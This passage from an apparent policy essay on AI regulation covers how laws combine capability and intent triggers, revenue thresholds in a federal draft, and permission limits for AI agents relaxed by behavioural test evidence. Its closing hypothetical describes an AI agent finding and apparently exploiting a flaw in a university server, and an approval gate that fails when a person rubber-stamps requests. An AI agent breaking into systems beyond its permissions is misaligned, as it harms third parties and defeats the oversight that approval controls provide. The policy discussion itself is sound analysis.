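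How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which triggers it uses. If a control applies only when a model is capable *and* its user is malicious, it misses all harm that no human intends. If either condition is enough, the control covers much more and costs more. Legislators can also narrow a rule unintentionally by adding a condition unrelated to danger. The June federal draft covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum points out, whereas the state laws use revenue only to identify large developers for extra duties. The federal draft would not have covered a small company running a very capable AI agent, even though that agent could do as much damage as a large company's.

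Evidence about propensity would then be most useful for relaxing the limits. A developer whose AI agent had behaved well in many varied tests, some designed by outsiders, could ask for wider permissions, and could lose them after an incident. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has the best information. Given METR's criticism, few developers could meet a high standard of proof today, so the default limits would have to be acceptable to ordinary businesses.

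In the bus-journey example, the developer's tests would have shown that the model could exploit software flaws, so the software firm would have had to block exploits or require approval for them. The AI agent would have found the flaw in the university's server, stopped, and sent the analyst a request for approval to break in. The analyst would have refused. An analyst who approved twenty such requests a day without reading them might have approved this one too, and the case would again have depended on what a person knew.
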